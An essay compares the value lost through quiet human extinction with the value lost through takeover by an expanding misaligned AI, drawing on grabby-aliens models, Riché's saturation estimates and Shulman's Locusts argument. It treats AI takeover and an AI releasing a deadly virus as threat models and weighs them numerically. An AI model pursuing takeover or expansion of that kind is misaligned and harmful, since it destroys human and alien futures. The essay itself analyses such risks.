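If advanced life requires six unlikely steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth has a million times Earth's chance of producing it, provided that chance is still small. About 95% of stars last longer than the sun, and some last around two thousand times longer. Unless the planets of these longer-lived stars are unsuitable for life, nearly all advanced life should appear long after today, so it is surprising that we are already here.

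Hanson and colleagues explain this with a deadline. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe and keep newcomers from developing in their territory, any species that evolves under an empty sky has to do so early. Their model has three parameters:

- The first is a power based on the number of hard steps. The timing of major events in Earth's history suggests a value between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle estimate.
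- The second is how often loud civilisations appear, which they estimate by treating today as a typical date for one to begin.
- The third is the speed of expansion, which they put at more than half the speed of light because we don't see any loud civilisations.

The estimate of speed relies on the fact that a fast civilisation arrives soon after its own light. If one set out from a billion light years away at 90% of the speed of light, it would arrive only about 110 million years after we could first see it. Slow civilisations would be visible for much longer before they arrived, so we would probably see some by now.

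On this model, loud civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe's volume. Each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and our descendants could meet one of these civilisations in roughly 200 million to two billion years. Any travellers who settled the Milky Way would probably come from another galaxy. We should expect even one other civilisation to have ever existed in our galaxy only if quiet civilisations outnumber loud ones by more than ten thousand to one.

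Soares reaches a compatible estimate, but he borrows many of his ideas from Hanson, so the agreement is weak evidence. He thinks the nearest aliens are probably more than 100 million light years away. Intelligent life might have evolved on Earth about 100 million years earlier if dinosaurs hadn't delayed it. If expanding aliens were common within 100 million light years, some would probably have had enough of a head start to get here before us.

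Suppose the nearest aliens are 500 million light years away. Soares says that if we destroyed ourselves, all the stellar fuel within that distance would go to waste. This seems too strong if the aliens expand. At half the speed of light, they would reach Earth a billion years after setting out, when most of the stars here would still be burning. But if a maximiser left Earth when the aliens left home, and travelled equally fast, the two would meet halfway, and everything on our side would already be paperclips.

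### How much of our share others would take

Maxime Riché's best guess in 2025 was that other civilisations would take at least 84% of humanity's potential share of the universe if humanity never spread into space. His conservative estimate was 64%.

Riché got both figures from earlier models. In 2019, Lukas Finnveden estimated that an expanding humanity would get about 5% of the space it could reach, because others would have taken the rest by the time we arrived. By his estimate, about 36% of that 5% would have stayed empty without us, and others would have taken the remaining 64%. Tristan Cook's 2022 simulations built on the model of loud civilisations. Riché measured the areas on one of Cook's charts and calculated that, on average, only 16% of humanity's share would go unused without us.

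These are averages over many possible universes, and they depend on how much weight each universe gets. Riché gives crowded universes a lot of weight because he assumes *evidential decision theory*. Under this theory, we should consider everything our act is evidence for, whereas under *causal decision theory* we should consider only what our act causes. A large enough universe contains exact copies of us who face the same choices, so our act is evidence for what they will do. Crowded universes contain more of these copies, so our choice matters more there.

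An example shows how much this matters. Suppose two universes are equally likely. In the sparse one, there is a single human civilisation, which could have 100 galaxies that nobody else will ever reach. In the crowded one, there are 1,000 copies of that civilisation, and each could have 10 galaxies, 9 of which others would otherwise take. If we count one human civilisation in each universe, the share that others would take is

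(0 + 9) / (100 + 10) ≈ 8%

If we count all the copies, it is

(0 + 1,000 × 9) / (100 + 1,000 × 10) ≈ 89%

Both calculations use the same probability of having neighbours and differ only in which consequences we count. When Riché leaves out the copies, his estimate falls to at most 50% using Cook's model and at most 1% using Finnveden's. Because the 84% figure includes the copies, it is not a simple forecast, and someone who accepts causal decision theory should use a much lower one.

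Treating our own existence as evidence that observers like us are common also gives crowded universes more weight. Finnveden found that this approach has the same practical implications as counting the copies, but it is also controversial. Cook found that if we instead reason as if we were a random sample from the observers who actually exist, it is about 85% likely that we will never meet an expanding civilisation. That result depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

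Riché also considers the delay before another civilisation arrived. Some stars would burn out in that time, and he guesses that this would lower the 84% to about 79%. But Earth may stay habitable for another one or two billion years, and a plague that killed only humans would leave many other animals behind, so the octopuses that eventually settle the galaxy might be descended from Earth's. If the evolution of intelligence was a hard step, though, a billion years probably wouldn't be enough.

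### Saturation and similarity

Riché's *Civ-Saturation Hypothesis* is that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources whether or not humanity becomes one of them. His *Civ-Similarity Hypothesis* is that humanity's civilisation would create about as much value from each unit of resources as the others would. If both are true, little value depends on whether humanity becomes spacefaring.

He expects similarity for two main reasons. First, we know so little about the far future that we can hardly predict what difference human ancestry would make to it. Second, getting into space may be so demanding that the species that manage it have a lot in common. He guesses that other civilisations would create 95% to 99% as much value as ours from the same resources, and uses 90% to be cautious. Since 0.84 × 0.9 ≈ 0.76, about three quarters of the value would survive our quiet extinction.

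Riché's 90% is relative to what humanity would achieve on average, including the chance that we build a misaligned AI. Suppose a civilisation from Earth has a 50% chance of being human-guided, and is worth 1 if it is and 0 if it isn't. Its expected value is then 0.5, so the aliens are worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Soares would value the aliens even lower.

### The displacement sum

We can now compare the two kinds of extinction. Let *f* be the share of our space that others would take, *a* the value of their use of it, and *p* the value of filling it with paperclips. A human-guided future in the same space is worth 1. Then

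V(quiet extinction) = f × a

V(maximiser) = p

The table gives some results:

| Case | f | a | p | Quiet extinction | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riché's best guess for f | 0.84 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.42 | 0 |
| Riché's conservative guess for f | 0.64 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Nobody else comes | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The newcomers' lives are mostly miserable | 0.84 | −0.5 | 0 | −0.42 | 0 |
| The maximiser's workers suffer | 0.84 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.42 | −0.1 |

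In the first case, quiet extinction loses 0.58 of the value of a human-guided future and a takeover by the maximiser loses all of it, so the takeover is about 1.7 times as bad. If nobody else is coming, the two are equally bad. If the newcomers are like the Babyeaters, the takeover is better than quiet extinction because the maximiser gets there before them.

*a* matters at least as much as *f*. With *f* at 0.84 and *a* taken from Soares's odds for evolved aliens, quiet extinction is worth about 0.17 on the easygoing scale, 0.01 on the fussy scale and −0.31 on the suffering-averse scale. Someone with fussy values can accept all of Riché's claims about saturation and still see almost no difference between the two extinctions.

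Those odds apply to aliens who have kept control of their AI. Soares makes a wild guess that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. If their machines expand too, they will turn some of our stars into paperclips even if we never build a maximiser. If a third of the newcomers are worth nothing and the rest are worth 0.5, *a* is about 0.33 and quiet extinction is worth 0.28.

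An AI from Earth might also do something better than make paperclips. Christiano's guess for an unaligned AI is 25%, which would set *p* at 0.25. Takeover would then still be worse than quiet extinction if the newcomers' use of the stars is worth 0.5, but better if it is worth 0.20.

Humans would displace the alien newcomers too, so in the first case a human-guided future adds only 0.58 to what would have happened without us. If the aliens used the stars more than about 1.2 times as well as we would, a human-guided expansion would make the universe worse than our quiet extinction would. A hedonist who expected Superhappies to come would have to take this possibility seriously.

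The sum covers only the space that humanity could have taken. A maximiser would presumably also want its neighbours' galaxies, but might not be able to take them. Soares expects spacefaring civilisations to have reached the same technological limits by the time they meet, and to trade because neither side can easily destroy the other. He was writing about humans with aligned AI, but a maximiser would have the same reason to avoid war with an equally advanced civilisation, though not to spare a much less advanced species that it could easily destroy.

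### Whether anyone is coming

There may be no other civilisations nearby. Estimates of how easily life begins differ by many orders of magnitude, and given this uncertainty, there is a substantial chance that we are the only intelligent life in the observable universe. No one has shown that travel between stars is practical, either. Other civilisations might destroy themselves with new technology, or choose a stable life at home over endless growth.

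If nobody can travel between stars, a maximiser is confined to the solar system and takes nothing from other civilisations. But if aliens could travel and prefer to stay at home, the maximiser will eventually reach and kill them, even though they add nothing to *f* because they were never going to use our stars. The two extinctions are therefore equally bad at *f* = 0 only if the space around us is empty and would have stayed that way.

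Critics also doubt that our early arrival is good evidence for loud civilisations. We may not be early, since the planets of small, long-lived stars may be unsuitable for life. The argument also resembles the Doomsday argument, according to which humanity will probably end soon because otherwise we would be surprisingly early among all the humans who will ever live. Both arguments require us to set aside what we know about our place in history and then treat that place as surprising. The same reasoning can count against loud civilisations. If they are about to fill the universe, nearly all observers will live later than we do and belong to one of them, so it is surprising that we live this early and don't belong to one.

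This is a serious problem for the claim that expanding civilisations exist, though the model is still useful for working out what such civilisations would do if they existed. More observations could help, but for now all the estimates rely on the history of one planet. That planet is also a biased sample, because nobody could ask the question on a planet where intelligent life had not evolved.

### Locusts and Eudaimonians

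Even if others come, competition might favour civilisations that produce little welfare. Carl Shulman imagines two civilisations that start to expand at about the same time. The Eudaimonians turn star systems into homes for great numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts care only about expanding as fast as possible, and produce much less welfare or even negative welfare. If happiness slows a civilisation's expansion, the Locusts will get nearly everything.

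Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would expand almost as fast as the Locusts. Both would send out self-replicating probes, each carrying an enormous store of data for navigating and building more probes. An instruction to create happy lives later would add very little to that data. If it slowed the probes by one part in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be only a hundredth of a light year behind after the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. The Eudaimonians could put all their resources into expansion at first and start creating happy lives once there was nothing left to claim.

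The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the race has to end, and a tiny disadvantage need not be fatal as it would be in an endless race. The instruction could also survive the journey unchanged, because computers can compare copies and correct errors much more reliably than animals can copy their genes. Hanson broadly agreed, but pointed out that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming a probe to be patient is easier than finding a human who is.

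One reader worried that the probes might suffer, perhaps feeling something like starvation when they ran out of energy. Shulman thought this suffering was unlikely to outweigh the later happiness, because probes would be mostly engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation.

His argument is a good reason to think that being Locusts wouldn't be enough for Locusts to win, but it leaves open how many civilisations start out as Locusts. If the two kinds split our space evenly, and Eudaimonians are worth 1 and Locusts 0, then *a* is 0.5 and quiet extinction is worth 0.42, as in the first row of the table. If Locusts take nine tenths of the space, quiet extinction is worth only 0.084. A paperclip maximiser behaves much like a Locust while it is expanding, so losing our stars to Locusts might be little better than losing them to paperclips.

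### Which extinctions are worse

If other civilisations would make good use of our stars, how bad human extinction is depends heavily on whether its cause goes on to expand into space. People who want to protect the far future often treat extinction as equally bad whatever the cause. Riché concludes that, for people who take an impartial view of the long-term future, preventing extinction by nuclear war or engineered disease is about 75% less important than it would be if no other civilisation were going to reach our stars.

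Suppose humanity avoids a plague and then has a 50% chance of a human-guided future and a 50% chance of building a maximiser. The expected value of the future is then 0.5. With *f* at 0.84 and *a* at 0.45, the universe would have been worth about 0.38 without us, so avoiding the plague gains only 0.12. Turning the maximiser into an aligned AI would gain 1. Even keeping a maximiser on Earth after it had killed everyone would gain 0.38, because other civilisations could still use the stars.

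This last possibility is the basis of what Riché calls "Plan B" AI safety, work on making things go less badly if alignment fails. For example, developers might train early AIs to actively prefer not to settle space, and remove that preference later if the AIs turned out to accept correction. This achieves nothing if no other civilisation would arrive, and makes things worse if the newcomers' lives are mostly miserable.

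Finnveden had reached a conditional version of Riché's conclusion in 2019. He argued that if it is good for other civilisations to settle the universe, we have some reason to put more effort into improving the future and less into preventing extinctions that AI doesn't cause, and to do the opposite if it is bad.

In 2022, Maxwell Tabarrok made a related argument about how discovering intelligent aliens nearby should change our priorities. Parfit had compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only the larger war would end human history. Tabarrok replied that if aliens would fill the universe anyway, the 99% who die in both wars matter more than the last 1%. He concluded that AI looks less dangerous by comparison, since it would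 be reasonable to take bigger risks for bigger gains. But one reader pointed out that a misaligned AI could destroy the aliens too. Tabarrok's premise is therefore a reason to worry less about nuclear war, but not about an expanding AI.

Another reader objected that after advanced AI, humanity could create far more value in our solar system than exists on Earth today, even if aliens stopped us from going much further. This objection is good if the aliens are too far away to use the solar system soon, but weaker over billions of years, when they might use the solar system equally well.

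An extinction caused by AI, like one from another cause, could leave the stars to other civilisations. Riché points out that an AI needs less ability to destroy humanity than to destroy humanity and survive. An AI that released a deadly virus and then stopped working when the power stations failed would cause this kind of quiet extinction.

The sum also implies that preventing the plague would lower the expected value of the far future if the chance of a human-guided future fell below 38% and the other numbers in the example stayed the same. That wouldn't make it right to let the plague happen, because the sum leaves out the deaths of more than eight billion people and their right not to be sacrificed, and it relies on guesses about aliens.
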